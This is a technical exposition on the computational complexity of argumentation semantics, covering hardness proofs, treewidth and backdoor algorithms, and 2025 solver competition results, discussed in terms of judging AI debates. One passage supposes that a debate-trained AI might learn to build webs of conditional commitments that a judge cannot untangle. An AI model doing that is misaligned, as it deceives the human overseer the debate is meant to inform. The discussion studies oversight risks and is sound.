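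The set {φ, x, not y} is admissible because its members don't attack each other and they attack every argument that attacks the set. Here x attacks C₁ and not x, while not y attacks C₂ and y. φ is therefore credulously accepted, and the set corresponds to the assignment "x true, y false", which satisfies the formula.

The same reasoning works for every formula of this form. If an assignment satisfies the formula, then φ and the arguments for that assignment form an admissible set, because those arguments attack every clause. Conversely, an admissible set that contains φ must attack every clause. Only variables and negated variables attack clauses, and the set can't contain both x and not x, so its members give an assignment that satisfies the formula. The translation is fast, so a fast test for credulous acceptance would also give a fast test for satisfiability.

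This graph has four stable extensions, which are also its preferred extensions.

| Truth values | Extension | Does φ stand? |
|---|---|---|
| x true, y false | {φ, x, not y} | yes |
| x false, y true | {φ, not x, y} | yes |
| both true | {C₂, x, y} | no |
| both false | {C₁, not x, not y} | no |

The grounded extension is empty because every argument in the graph has an attacker, so the list in the grounded procedure starts empty and the procedure stops at once. If we add the clauses "(x or not y)" and "(not x or y)", the formula becomes unsatisfiable and φ is no longer credulously accepted, but the grounded extension is still empty. Grounded semantics therefore gives no verdict for either the satisfiable formula or the unsatisfiable one.

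Something similar could happen in a debate. Suppose Alice defends an account of a car accident, and Bob raises objections that she can answer by taking positions on disputed details, such as whether the road was wet. A wet road might explain the long skid but contradict what she said about the driver's speed. She needs one consistent set of positions that answers every objection. With 50 disputed details, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. A cautious judge who accepts only what follows from uncontested arguments will leave every detail undecided, and therefore the account too.

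Adding one argument r to the graph, with φ as its only attacker, gives the coNP result for stable semantics. A stable extension contains r exactly when it leaves out φ, so r is in every stable extension exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

### Why sceptical acceptance is harder under preferred semantics

To show that an argument is not in every stable extension, one only needs to produce a stable extension that omits it. Anyone can check that the set is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. Under preferred semantics, the counterexample must be a preferred extension, which is much harder to check. An admissible set that omits the argument is not enough, because it might be part of a larger admissible set that includes the argument. The empty set, for example, is always admissible and omits every argument.

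An argument is in every preferred extension exactly when, for every admissible set without it, there is a larger admissible set that contains that set. This "for every, there is" pattern is typical of Π₂P.

*Facets in Argumentation* (Fichte, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a reduction from formulas with the same pattern. In a slightly adapted example, the question is whether for every x there is a y that makes "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" true. The reduction adds a helper h to the seven-argument graph. The helper attacks itself, y and not y, and φ attacks h. No admissible set can contain h, so an admissible set that includes y or not y must also include φ to defend against h.

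The answer is yes, since y can always take the opposite value to x. In the graph, {x} can be extended to {φ, x, not y}, and {not x} can be extended to {φ, not x, y}. These are the only two preferred extensions, so φ is in both.

If we change the formula to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", it is false whenever x is false. The set {not x} is admissible, but it can't grow to include φ, because it would then have to contain both y and not y, which attack each other. {not x} is therefore a preferred extension without φ, so φ is not sceptically accepted. Showing that {not x} can't grow only required ruling out two values of y. With 100 variables in place of y, it would require proving that a 100-variable formula has no satisfying assignment.

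Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics does not require this check, because any admissible set containing the argument can be expanded into a preferred extension that still contains it. Semi-stable and stage semantics do require it, because a set with a larger range may leave the argument out. Showing that the argument belongs to even one extension therefore requires showing that no other candidate set has a larger range.

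The result for stage semantics is more surprising, since finding a conflict-free set is trivial, and finding one that can't grow only requires adding arguments until no more fit. Dvořák infers that maximizing the range is harder than maximizing the set itself. He also shows that his hardness results for semi-stable and stage semantics hold for graphs without self-attacking arguments, which makes them more relevant to debate, since debaters rarely make a single statement that refutes itself.

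### When arguments must first be built

The results in the table apply to a graph that has already been built. Dvořák and Dunne distinguish three tasks in formal argumentation: constructing arguments and their conflicts from a knowledge base, finding sets of arguments that can stand together, and drawing conclusions from those sets. The complexity results above cover only the second task.

Building the arguments can take exponential time by itself. Suppose a conclusion q needs 20 premises, and either of two assumptions would establish each premise. This takes 41 rules, two for each premise and one for q. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose the supporting assumptions, so the full graph contains over a million arguments for q alone. An algorithm that runs in time linear in the size of the graph then takes time exponential in the size of the rule base.

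Sometimes we can avoid drawing the graph. In assumption-based argumentation, arguments start from assumptions, each of which has a stated contrary, and a set of assumptions attacks another if it derives the contrary of one of its members. If the rules are simple if-then rules and never conclude an assumption, we can test whether a set S of assumptions is admissible like this:

1. Derive everything that follows from S. If this includes the contrary of a member of S, then S attacks itself and fails.
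2. Delete every assumption whose contrary S derives, since S has an answer to any argument that uses it.
3. Derive everything that follows from the remaining assumptions. If this includes the contrary of a member of S, then S has left an attack unanswered. Otherwise S is admissible.

Each step takes polynomial time in the size of the rule base, however many arguments the rules could generate. Credulous acceptance of an assumption therefore stays in NP. A similar method computes the grounded set of assumptions in polynomial time.

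The shortcut depends on deriving consequences quickly. If the arguments use full propositional logic, even the grounded calculation can be hard. For example, if a debater makes a single assumption that only a set of agreed facts could attack, the assumption stands exactly when the facts do not entail its contrary. Deciding this is as hard as satisfiability. The thesis *Computational Aspects of Formal Argumentation* develops algorithms for assumption-based argumentation and ASPIC+, and reports promising running times for prototypes.

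### Counting positions

A judge might want to know what share of the extensions contain an argument, rather than only whether some or all of them do. In the seven-argument graph, φ is in two of the four stable extensions, so its share is one half.

That requires counting. In graphs translated from formulas, each satisfying assignment gives exactly one stable extension containing φ. Counting those extensions is therefore the same as counting satisfying assignments, the standard problem for the class #P ("sharp P"). #P contains the problems of counting the witnesses to an NP question, rather than deciding whether one exists.

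Fichte and colleagues report that the complexity of counting extensions ranges from #P to #·coNP, depending on the semantics. In #·coNP, even checking one of the objects to be counted can be a coNP problem. They explain the jump in difficulty with the known theorem that a polynomial-time algorithm with exact counts from a #P oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including all the acceptance problems in the table. Approximate counting is easier and stays within the third level of the hierarchy.

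As an alternative that takes less computation, they propose finding the arguments that belong to some extensions but not all, which they call facets. Deciding whether an argument is a facet is NP-complete under stable and complete semantics and Σ₂P-complete under preferred, semi-stable and stage semantics. All seven arguments in the formula graph are facets, so none of them is settled. Facets show which points are still open but not how much support each has, because an argument is a facet whether it belongs to one extension out of a thousand or to 999.

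Another measure is how far apart the positions are. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* defines the distance between two extensions as the number of arguments that belong to exactly one of them. For example, {φ, x, not y} and {C₂, x, y} are at distance 4, while {C₁, not x, not y} and {C₂, x, y}, which share no arguments, are at distance 6. Deciding whether a graph has two stable extensions at least k apart is NP-complete. The problem remains NP-complete for sets that only have to be conflict-free, although nearly every other standard question about such sets is easy.

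### Infinite graphs

A graph of everything the debaters could say might be infinite. Structured argumentation can also produce infinitely many arguments from a finite set of rules, for example when each of two rules uses the other's conclusion as a premise and a derivation can repeat the loop any number of times. Andrews and San Mauro note that the acceptance problems for infinite graphs in general are about as hard as they could be. No amount of finite computation gives useful evidence for or against an argument.

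Their 2025 results concern infinite graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers. The acceptance problems are still incomputable, but under admissibility-based semantics they become far easier, and a finite calculation can provide evidence.

A computer can test whether some admissible set contains an argument *a* by numbering the arguments and, at stage k, listing every way of marking the first k of them "in" or "out", with *a* marked "in" once it appears. It crosses out a marking if two "in" arguments attack each other, or if an "in" argument has an attacker whose own attackers are all "out". Because each argument has finitely many attackers, every violation shows up at some finite stage. If every marking has been crossed out at some stage, no admissible set contains *a*. Otherwise, König's lemma guarantees an infinite marking that breaks no rule, and its "in" arguments form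 an admissible set containing *a*. The search therefore confirms in finite time that *a* is rejected, but runs forever if *a* is accepted.

For the grounded extension, by contrast, a computer can confirm that an argument is accepted, because in these graphs each member enters after finitely many rounds. But it may never find out that an argument will not enter.

The algorithm must also be able to list each argument's attackers. Knowing that the list is finite isn't enough, as an example from Andrews and San Mauro shows. In it, argument n attacks argument m exactly when computer program m stops at step n. Each argument has at most one attacker, but deciding whether it has one requires solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

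This restriction would be reasonable for AI debate if statements had a length limit, because each statement would then have only finitely many possible replies, though the debate could still go on forever. Real debates end, however. No finite transcript can settle a question of this kind if the evidence always points the same way.

### Does argumentation theory make truth-seeking tractable?

If "tractable" means solvable in polynomial time, as it usually does in complexity theory, the table contradicts Pecher's claim about truth-seeking in debate for most of the semantics it covers. For a given finite graph, the only tractable problem is deciding whether an argument is in the grounded extension, which is the same as sceptical acceptance under complete semantics. Every other acceptance problem in the table is NP-hard or coNP-hard. ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation, the two structured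 systems that Pecher cites, also require computation to build the arguments.

Pecher may mean only that debate is a well-defined, computable problem, since the thesis contrasts it with a "purely qualitative social phenomenon". This is true for finite graphs, but it doesn't show that a debate will reach its verdict with a reasonable amount of computation.

A more practical defence of the claim is that solvers often do well despite the hardness results. Fichte and colleagues describe credulous and sceptical acceptance as "reasonably fast to compute", although their paper relies on the NP and second-level results. These statements are compatible because, as Dvořák and Dunne explain, a worst-case bound describes the input on which the algorithm takes longest for each size of graph. The bound does not measure how often such inputs come up.

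### What this means for short debates

Hardness results concern how the work grows with the size of the graph, so we can infer very little from them about a graph with 20 arguments. Such a graph has about a million sets of arguments. A computer testing a billion sets per second would check them all in a thousandth of a second, and could then compare the admissible ones to find the preferred extensions. At the same speed, checking every set would take about 18 minutes for 40 arguments, 13 days for 50 and 36 years for 60. Checking every set is a crude method, and real solvers avoid most of the search.

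Many transcripts have an even simpler structure. If each statement attacks only earlier statements, the graph has no cycles, all six semantics agree, and the grounded procedure gives the verdict in linear time. The formula graph is hard because each variable adds its own pair of arguments that attack each other. A short debate with only one such pair, the two competing answers, can't encode a large formula this way, and the solver has only two cases to try.

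A short debate can still be hard to judge. Complexity theory measures the number of arguments and attacks, not the effort needed to establish that an attack is sound. "This program has a security flaw" and "No, it doesn't" make a graph with two arguments, but deciding which attacks it should contain may require checking 10,000 lines of code. One statement can also contain dozens of separate claims, so a ten-turn transcript could easily become a graph with hundreds of arguments.

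Worst cases also matter more when someone has a reason to create them. People arguing about holidays are unlikely to encode a hard satisfiability problem by accident, but an AI system trained to win might learn to make a web of conditional commitments that the judge can't untangle. A debater who has a consistent position can help the judge by stating it. In the formula example, Alice can announce "x is true and y is false", and the judge then only has to check ten attacks. If no consistent position exists, Bob may have no comparably short way to prove it.

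## Proofs and solver tests for graphs of restricted structure

The graphs in the hardness proofs contain many pairs of arguments that attack each other, and shared objections link these pairs. Graphs with a simpler structure can be easy to evaluate, even under semantics for which evaluation is NP-hard or worse in general. The relevance to AI debate depends on which structures make evaluation easier and whether debates have them.

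### Four easy classes

Dvořák studies four classes of graph that allow fast evaluation: acyclic graphs, graphs without even-length cycles, symmetric graphs and bipartite graphs. Acyclic graphs need no new method, because all six semantics agree on them and the grounded procedure gives the verdict.

The grounded procedure is also enough for graphs with cycles, provided no cycle has even length. Suppose an admissible set S contains an argument x that is not in the grounded extension G. Then x has an attacker y that G does not attack, since otherwise G would defend x and contain it. S must defend x, so it contains some x′ that attacks y, and x′ is not in G because G does not attack y. Repeating this gives an endless walk backwards through x, y, x′, y′ and so on, alternating between arguments in S and arguments outside it. In a finite graph the walk must revisit an argument, and because it alternates,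 the resulting cycle has even length. So if the graph has no even cycles, every admissible set lies inside G, which makes G the only preferred extension, the only semi-stable one and the only possible stable one. The proof does not cover stage semantics, which does not require admissibility. For example, the three witnesses who call each other liars in a circle form an odd cycle, and that graph has three stage extensions.

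In a symmetric graph, every attack is mutual. If no argument attacks itself, every conflict-free set is admissible because its members attack all their attackers. Every argument is then credulously accepted, and only unattacked arguments are sceptically accepted. This holds for all the semantics in the earlier table except grounded, which accepts only the unattacked arguments. Symmetric graphs are a poor model of debate. If the passport objection and the reply about expedited service attacked each other, the reply would no longer defeat the objection.

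Bipartite graphs matter most for AI debate. A graph is bipartite if its arguments split into two groups with no attacks inside either group. A transcript has this structure whenever neither debater's statements attack one another, with Alice's statements in one group and Bob's in the other. Dunne, in *Computational Properties of Argument Systems Satisfying Graph-theoretic Constraints*, gives a polynomial-time test for credulous acceptance in such graphs. To test one of Alice's arguments:

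1. Find every argument of Alice's that has an attacker which none of her remaining arguments attacks.
2. Delete those arguments, along with their attacks on Bob's side.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete. Her remaining arguments are exactly the ones that belong to some preferred extension.

In the mutual version of the holiday debate, Alice has arguments a (Alaska) and c (the passport objection). Bob's d attacks c, and none of Alice's arguments attacks d, so c is deleted. Bali attacks a, but a attacks Bali in return, so a stays. The same test deletes none of Bob's arguments.

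Sceptical acceptance is also easy to decide. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that every preferred extension is stable in a graph without odd cycles, and this covers all bipartite graphs. In such graphs an argument is sceptically accepted exactly when none of its attackers is credulously accepted. Alaska and Bali each have a credulously accepted attacker, so neither is sceptically accepted, while d is accepted because it has no attackers. Since a stable extension always exists in these graphs, the results also hold for semi-stable and stage semantics.

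So the hardness results for single arguments apply to a graph of everything the debaters could say, but not to a two-sided debate in which each side is consistent, however many cycles that debate contains. In the car-accident example, Alice could say that the road was wet or that it was dry, and these two claims attack each other. Once she commits to one consistent account, the attacks within her side disappear.

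Dunne proved that deciding whether two given arguments can stand together remains NP-complete even for bipartite graphs. His proof uses formulas in which each clause contains only plain variables or only negated ones. Suppose Alice claims that some assignment satisfies all the plain clauses, and Bob claims the same for the negated clauses. Alice can defend her claim by making every variable true, and Bob can defend his by making every variable false. To accept both claims at once, a judge needs a single assignment that satisfies the whole formula. A judge who only wants to know whether the argument for Alaska stands avoids this problem, but a judge who wants to combine one of Alice's points with one of Bob's may not.

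Adding a third debater also removes the advantage. Dunne shows that if the arguments split into three groups with no attacks within a group, credulous acceptance is again NP-complete and sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is again Π₂P-complete.

### Restrictions that do not help

Dunne proved that the problems remain as hard when each argument makes at most two attacks and receives at most two, so a debate designer can't rely on such a limit to keep evaluation easy. Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ all attack x. Dunne adds two helper arguments, z₁ and z₂, so that y₂ and y₃ attack z₂ instead of x, z₂ attacks z₁, and z₁ and y₁ attack x. If y₂ or y₃ stands, z₂ falls, z₁ stands and x falls, as it did in the original graph. Repeating this step leaves every argument with at most two attackers, and a similar construction limits the attacks that each argument makes. The graph grows only polynomially.

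Restricting the graph to be planar doesn't make these problems easier either. A graph is planar if it can be drawn without any arrows crossing. Dunne replaces each crossing in the graph of a formula with a small planar group of arguments that has the same effect as the two original attacks. His example, a formula with four variables and three clauses, has eleven crossings. For planar graphs, credulous acceptance stays NP-complete, even when each argument makes and receives at most two attacks, and sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics stays Π₂P-complete.

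Both restrictions allow a graph to have many separate routes between its distant parts, a kind of interconnection that treewidth measures. For example, a square grid of 100 by 100 arguments has many such routes, even though it is planar and each argument has at most four neighbours.

### Treewidth

To define treewidth, ignore the direction of the attacks and group the arguments into overlapping sets called bags. A tree decomposition arranges the bags in a tree so that:

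- every argument is in at least one bag
- whenever one argument attacks another, some bag contains both
- the bags that contain any given argument form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width among its decompositions. The holiday debate has the bags {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, so its treewidth is 1, whether or not Alaska and Bali attack each other. A ring of arguments has treewidth 2, the 100-by-100 grid has treewidth 100, and a graph of 100 arguments all linked to one another has treewidth 99.

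Each bag separates the graph. In the holiday debate, for example, d can affect a only through b and c. An algorithm can therefore work through the tree one bag at a time, keeping only the information that later bags need.

Dunne used Courcelle's theorem to show that, in principle, bounded treewidth makes several argumentation problems tractable. By this theorem, an algorithm that is given a tree decomposition of a graph of bounded treewidth can decide in linear time any property written in monadic second-order logic. Formulas in this logic can quantify over sets of arguments. Dunne wrote formulas for several properties, including whether a graph has a stable extension and whether it has a sceptically accepted argument. To decide whether a particular argument is accepted, his method also needed a bound on the number of attacks per argument. Dvořák, Pichler and Woltran removed this requirement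 in 2012.

Courcelle's theorem typically produces algorithms with enormous constant factors, so *Treewidth for Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks*, by Dvořák, König and Woltran, also gives a direct algorithm for stable semantics. It uses dynamic programming, which solves small parts of the problem, stores the results in tables and combines them.

### A dynamic programme on four witnesses

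Suppose four witnesses stand in a circle and each calls the next one a liar, so 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, 3 attacks 4 and 4 attacks 1. Two bags are enough, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. For ordinary attacks, the algorithm gives each argument in a bag one of three labels:

- *in*: the candidate extension contains it
- *out*: the extension leaves it out, and the algorithm has already found an accepted argument that attacks it
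- *pending*: the extension leaves it out, but the algorithm has yet to find an accepted attacker.

For the first bag, the algorithm lists every labelling in which no accepted argument attacks another.

| Accepted so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | pending | pending | pending | no |
| 1 | in | out | pending | yes |
| 2 | pending | in | out | yes |
| 3 | pending | pending | in | no |
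| 1 and 3 | in | out | in | yes |

Argument 2 isn't in the other bag, so the algorithm will find no more attacks on it. The algorithm deletes any row that still has 2 as pending, because that row can't become a stable extension. It then drops the column for 2, adds argument 4 and extends each of the three remaining rows in every consistent way.

| Accepted so far | 1 | 3 | 4 | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
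| 1 | in | pending | pending | no |
| 2 | pending | out | pending | no |
| 2 and 4 | out | out | in | yes |
| 1 and 3 | in | in | out | yes |

No bags remain, so every row with a pending label fails. The stable extensions are {2, 4} and {1, 3}, so each witness is credulously accepted but none is sceptically accepted.

The column of accepted arguments is there only for the reader. The algorithm adds a yes-or-no mark to each row to decide whether a stable extension contains argument 2, and a number to each row to count the extensions.

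With four witnesses, there are only sixteen sets to check, so there is little work to save. A ring of 100 witnesses has about 10³⁰ sets, but 98 bags of three witnesses each cover it. With three labels per argument, each table has at most 27 rows, and all the tables together have fewer than 3,000 rows.

### How the tables grow

A graph of treewidth k has a tree decomposition with bags of at most k + 1 arguments, so each table has at most 3ᵏ⁺¹ rows. The slowest step is combining the tables where two branches of the tree meet. Two rows match only if they have the same accepted arguments. Each argument then has five possible pairs of labels, *in* with *in* and the four combinations of *out* and *pending*, so at most 5ᵏ⁺¹ pairs of rows match.

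| Treewidth | Most rows in a table | Most pairs where branches meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 2 | 27 | 125 |
| 5 | 729 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 177,147 | about 49 million |
| 20 | about 10 billion | about 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 30 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 5 × 10²¹ |

Conflicts rule out many of these rows, so the first bag of the witness example had five rows instead of 27. Still, the table shows why the length of a debate matters much less than its treewidth. Doubling the number of arguments at a fixed treewidth roughly doubles the work, but adding one to the treewidth can multiply the work by five.

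The algorithm also needs a decomposition to start from. For any fixed k, another algorithm finds a decomposition of width k in linear time if one exists. In practice, solvers use fast heuristics that may return a decomposition of somewhat larger width.

### Matching lower bounds

Fichte, Hecher and colleagues reach similar upper bounds in *Decomposition-Guided Reductions for Argumentation and Treewidth* by translating argument graphs into logical formulas, so that they can use existing satisfiability (SAT) solvers. The obvious translation for stable semantics has a clause for each argument, requiring the extension to contain the argument or one of its attackers. An argument with 50 attackers produces a clause with 51 variables, which can make the formula's treewidth large even when the graph's is small. Their translation splits the clause along the graph's tree decomposition, using extra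 variables to record whether an accepted attacker has appeared so far. Each bag in the formula's decomposition is then at most five times as large as the corresponding bag in the graph's.

Solving a formula of treewidth k takes time 2^O(k) multiplied by a polynomial in its size, so the same bound holds for deciding acceptance under stable semantics. It also holds for credulous acceptance under complete and preferred semantics.

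A much faster algorithm probably doesn't exist. The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that, for some constant s > 0, no algorithm can decide every formula with n variables and three literals per clause in time 2ˢⁿ, ignoring polynomial factors. The formula graphs from the previous section have a tree decomposition of width 2n + 1, in which each clause has its own bag containing that clause, φ and all 2n variables and negated variables. An algorithm that took only 2^o(k) time on graphs of treewidth k would therefore decide satisfiability in 2^o(n) time and refute the hypothesis. Here o(k) means an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Fichte and colleagues use this kind of limit to show that no translation into formulas can shrink the treewidth substantially.

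Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics takes double-exponential time, 2^(2^O(k)). The extra time comes from checking that no larger admissible set contains the candidate extension. This can't be checked within one bag, because a larger set that looks possible in one part of the graph may turn out to be inadmissible several bags later. Each row therefore has to store a labelling for the candidate extension together with all the labellings that a larger set could still have.

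The number of labellings is already exponential in k, and a row can contain any set of them. At treewidth 5, three labels per argument give 729 labellings and about 10²¹⁹ sets of labellings. Few of these sets would arise in any actual graph, but under the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm takes time double exponential in k in the worst case, because the same bound holds for formulas with two quantifiers. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics doesn't require this check, so it avoids the double exponential.

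### Clique-width for dense graphs

Treewidth is large for any dense graph, even a very regular one. If a debate has 30 rival answers that all attack each other, its treewidth is at least 29, although the pattern takes one sentence to describe. Clique-width captures this regularity. It is the smallest number of colours needed to build a graph with four operations:

1. create an argument of some colour
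2. place two finished graphs side by side
3. change every argument of one colour to another colour
4. draw an attack from every argument of one colour to every argument of another.

Two colours are enough to build the graph of the 30 answers. We start with one red answer. At each step, we add a blue answer, draw attacks in both directions between it and every red answer, and then turn it red. We repeat this until all 30 answers are included.

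The holiday debate needs three colours. The construction starts with d in red and c in blue, and draws the attack from red to blue. It then turns d green, since all of d's attacks are now drawn. Next, it adds b in red, draws the attack from blue to red, and turns c green. Finally, it adds a in blue and draws the attacks between a and b.

In *Structure-Aware Encodings of Argumentation Properties for Clique-width*, Mahmood, Hecher and colleagues (2025) translate argument graphs into formulas while increasing clique-width by only a constant factor. Their upper and lower bounds have the same form as those for treewidth: running time is single exponential in the clique-width for stable, admissible and complete semantics, and double exponential for preferred, semi-stable and stage semantics, again except for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics. The lower bounds assume the exponential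 time hypothesis.

Every class of graphs with bounded treewidth also has bounded clique-width, so clique-width covers more graphs, but good constructions are harder to find. For a fixed clique-width k, known polynomial-time methods only guarantee a construction whose number of colours is some function of k. This number appears in the exponent, so the overhead can be large.

### Collective attacks and directed measures

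Joint attacks, such as two small objections that defeat the argument for Bali only when combined, need a different definition of treewidth. Dvořák, König and Woltran compare two definitions, each based on a different graph. The primal graph links each member of an attacking set to the target. The incidence graph adds a node for each joint attack and links that node to the attackers and the target.

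Low treewidth helps only when it is measured on the incidence graph. The primal graph shows which arguments take part in attacks but not how they combine. With three objections to Bali, it is the same whether one objection is enough, any two are enough, or all three are necessary. Dvořák and colleagues encode a formula using an argument φ and one joint attack on it for each clause, which succeeds if every literal in the clause is false. In the primal graph, each variable forms a triangle with its negation and φ, so the treewidth is 2 however complicated the formula is. Credulous acceptance is therefore NP-complete at primal-treewidth 2. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is Π₂P-complete at primal-treewidth 3.

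The incidence graph includes each joint attack as a node, so its treewidth reflects the complexity of the formula. All the standard acceptance problems are fixed-parameter tractable when parameterised by this treewidth, k, and the dynamic programme for stable semantics has the same factor of 5ᵏ. For ordinary attacks, the two measures give the same value.

Some alternatives to treewidth take the direction of attacks into account, but a low value on such a measure does not guarantee that acceptance is easy to decide, even in ordinary argument graphs. Cycle rank, for example, counts how many rounds it takes to destroy all cycles if each round can delete one argument from every strongly connected part of the graph (a part in which every argument can reach every other by following arrows). In the formula graphs of the previous section, the only cycles are the pairs x and not x. A single round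 destroys them all, so the cycle rank is 1 for every formula, yet credulous acceptance is still NP-complete. The difficulty comes from clauses that link many pairs without creating longer cycles. Treewidth counts these links because it ignores direction.

### When judges rank values

Two judges may agree about every attack and still disagree about the outcome because they rank values differently. In a value-based graph, each argument promotes a value, such as economic growth or sustainability, and an attack fails if the judge ranks the target's value above the attacker's. An argument is subjectively accepted if some ranking accepts it and objectively accepted if every ranking does. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives an example with six arguments about a city development project and three values: sustainability, economics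 and traffic. Each argument is accepted under at least one of the six rankings, but only two are accepted under all of them.

Ten values can be ranked in over 3.6 million ways, and a simple graph structure doesn't remove this problem. Dunne proved that subjective acceptance is NP-complete and objective acceptance coNP-complete even when the graph is a binary tree, which has treewidth 1. An algorithm can normally handle each branch of a tree separately, but here the branches share values. If a judge ranks sustainability above economics to save an argument in one branch, the same ranking applies in every other branch.

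Kim and colleagues account for this by adding a link between any two arguments that promote the same value. If the resulting graph has bounded treewidth, an algorithm can decide both kinds of acceptance in linear time. They also disproved Dunne's conjecture that the problems become easy when at most two arguments share a value. This restriction makes the problems easy on bipartite graphs, but not on graphs in general.

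### Backdoors

A graph can have large treewidth because of a part that is easy to solve for another reason. For example, 50 arguments that each attack all the later ones have treewidth 49, but the attacks form no cycles, so the grounded procedure solves the graph immediately. A backdoor is a set of arguments whose removal leaves a graph in an easy class. If the backdoor is small, an algorithm can try every labelling of its arguments and then work out the rest quickly.

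*Tractable Abstract Argumentation via Backdoor-Treewidth* (Dvořák, Hecher and colleagues, 2022) combines backdoors with treewidth. In its example, two parties negotiate an agreement on several subtopics. The discussion of each subtopic is easy by itself, but a further discussion connects them through claims such as "if we accept this point about x, we should accept that point about y". The arguments in this connecting discussion form the backdoor. The complexity of the backdoor's structure is measured by the treewidth of its torso, a graph containing only the backdoor arguments. Two arguments in the torso are linked if one attacks the other or if both are adjacent to the same connected piece of the graph left after removing the backdoor. Backdoor-treewidth is the smallest torso treewidth among all possible backdoors.

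Backdoor-treewidth can be small when treewidth and backdoor size are both large. In the paper's example, four arguments attack one another without forming a cycle, and this group is attached to a star with three self-attacking arguments at its points. The treewidth is 3. The smallest backdoor to an acyclic graph also has size 3, because each self-attacking argument is a cycle that the backdoor must remove. Adding the star's centre to the backdoor makes it larger but reduces the torso to a star, which has treewidth 1. Adding more arguments to the group raises the treewidth, and adding more points to the star raises the backdoor size, but the backdoor-treewidth remains 1.

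Dvořák and colleagues prove fixed-parameter tractability for stable and complete semantics, provided that the backdoor is given and its removal leaves a graph with no cycles or no even cycles. Backdoors to symmetric and bipartite graphs do not give tractability, even at backdoor-treewidth 0. The bipartite case matters for debate because a single conclusion that depends on a point from each side is enough to make a two-sided debate hard. Suppose an argument r is added with two attackers, one attacked only by Alice's claim p and the other only by Bob's claim q. Then r can be accepted only if p and q can be accepted together, which is NP-complete to decide by the earlier result about pairs of arguments, yet removing r makes the graph bipartite again.

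Deciding whether a graph has a backdoor to acyclicity with width at most k is NP-complete when k is part of the input, so their solver uses a heuristic to search for a low-width backdoor for up to 30 seconds.

They tested the solver on counting extensions, with limits of 1,200 seconds and 16 GB of memory per graph. The main comparison used 1,134 composite graphs, built by combining small graphs from a solver competition, generated graphs, or both. The generated graphs mix dense parts, which raise treewidth, with sparse parts full of cycles, which raise backdoor size. The table gives the number of graphs for which each solver counted the stable extensions. Clingo is a general-purpose logic-programming solver.

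| Graphs (378 in each group) | Backdoor-treewidth | Treewidth alone | Clingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition graphs | 279 | 378 | 31 |
| Generated graphs | 377 | 184 | 129 |
| Mixed | 252 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 908 | 862 | 220 |

Backdoor-treewidth solved more graphs overall only because of the generated graphs. On the other two groups, treewidth solved 678 graphs and backdoor-treewidth 531. The two methods complement each other. Running the treewidth method for 200 seconds and then the backdoor method for the remaining 1,000 solved 1,110 graphs, or 98%. The comparison with clingo provides little evidence about deciding acceptance, since clingo counts extensions by listing them, which is impractical when there are billions.

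The solved graphs had estimated widths of at most 16. At width 16, the worst-case table for stable semantics has over 100 million rows, so these results are consistent with the exponential bounds.

### The 2025 solver competition

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) compares solvers on a shared set of graphs. *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) announced the final results of the latest edition in February 2026. The organisers, Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, describe the set-up in their slides, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*. They used 322 graphs with at least 100 arguments each, taking up to 20 graphs from each existing source and up to 30 from each new one. For each graph they picked a random argument to ask about, excluding arguments that attack themselves or have no attackers. Solvers in the main track had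 1,200 seconds and 32 GB of memory per problem.

The organisers ranked solvers by average score, counting a solved problem as the number of seconds it took and an unsolved one as 2,400. These scores give only a lower bound on the share of problems solved. A solver that averages 88.2, for example, can have failed on at most 88.2 / 2,400, or 3.7%, of the problems, even if it solved the rest instantly. The table applies this bound to the scores in ICCMA's *Results and Data*.

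| Problem | Best solver | Average score | Share solved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, stable | Fudge | 72.9 | 97.0% |
| Credulous, complete or preferred | mu-toksia | 88.2 | 96.3% |
| Sceptical, stable | Fudge | 103.2 | 95.7% |
| Sceptical, preferred | mu-toksia | 127.2 | 94.7% |
| Credulous, semi-stable | mu-toksia | 136.6 | 94.3% |
| Sceptical, semi-stable | Scallop | 173.0 | 92.8% |

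The three problems from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy have the highest scores, which agrees with the theory. But the gap is small. For mu-toksia, sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics scored only about 1.4 times as high as credulous acceptance. It seems that either the worst cases in the proofs are uncommon in these graphs, or the modern SAT solvers that the top solvers rely on handle them well.

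A separate heuristics track gave solvers only 60 seconds and allowed wrong answers. Its best entries correctly answered 304 of the 322 credulous questions under complete semantics and 306 of the sceptical questions under preferred semantics, about 95% in each case. A judge has less reason to trust these faster answers, because a heuristic "yes" may be wrong, whereas a main-track solver that answers yes to a credulous question must also supply a set of arguments that proves it.

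Two other tracks are closer to a debate in progress. In the dynamics track, the graph changes between questions, as it would after each new statement. Scallop had the best average score in that track for credulous acceptance under complete semantics, 354.8, compared with 93.6 for Scallop on fixed graphs. In the assumption-based argumentation track, solvers start from assumptions and rules instead of a finished graph. The best solver, ASPforABA, averaged 293.9 on the same type of question, so it solved at least 87.8% of the 320 problems. That doesn't prove that starting from rules is harder in general, because 120 of the problems came from a generator designed to make them hard. Another 120 came from a generator inspired by a real application, and the organisers describe these as computationally simple.

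The competition graphs do not much resemble debates. Their sources include three standard models of random networks (Erdős–Rényi, Barabási–Albert and Watts–Strogatz), generators that control the number of stable extensions or the size of the grounded extension, and graphs based on planning problems, traffic networks and logical databases. The organisers list no source of recorded debates, and the minimum of 100 arguments would exclude most of those anyway. The 22 DebatePedia debates mentioned earlier average only about 12 links each, and their graphs have no cycles.

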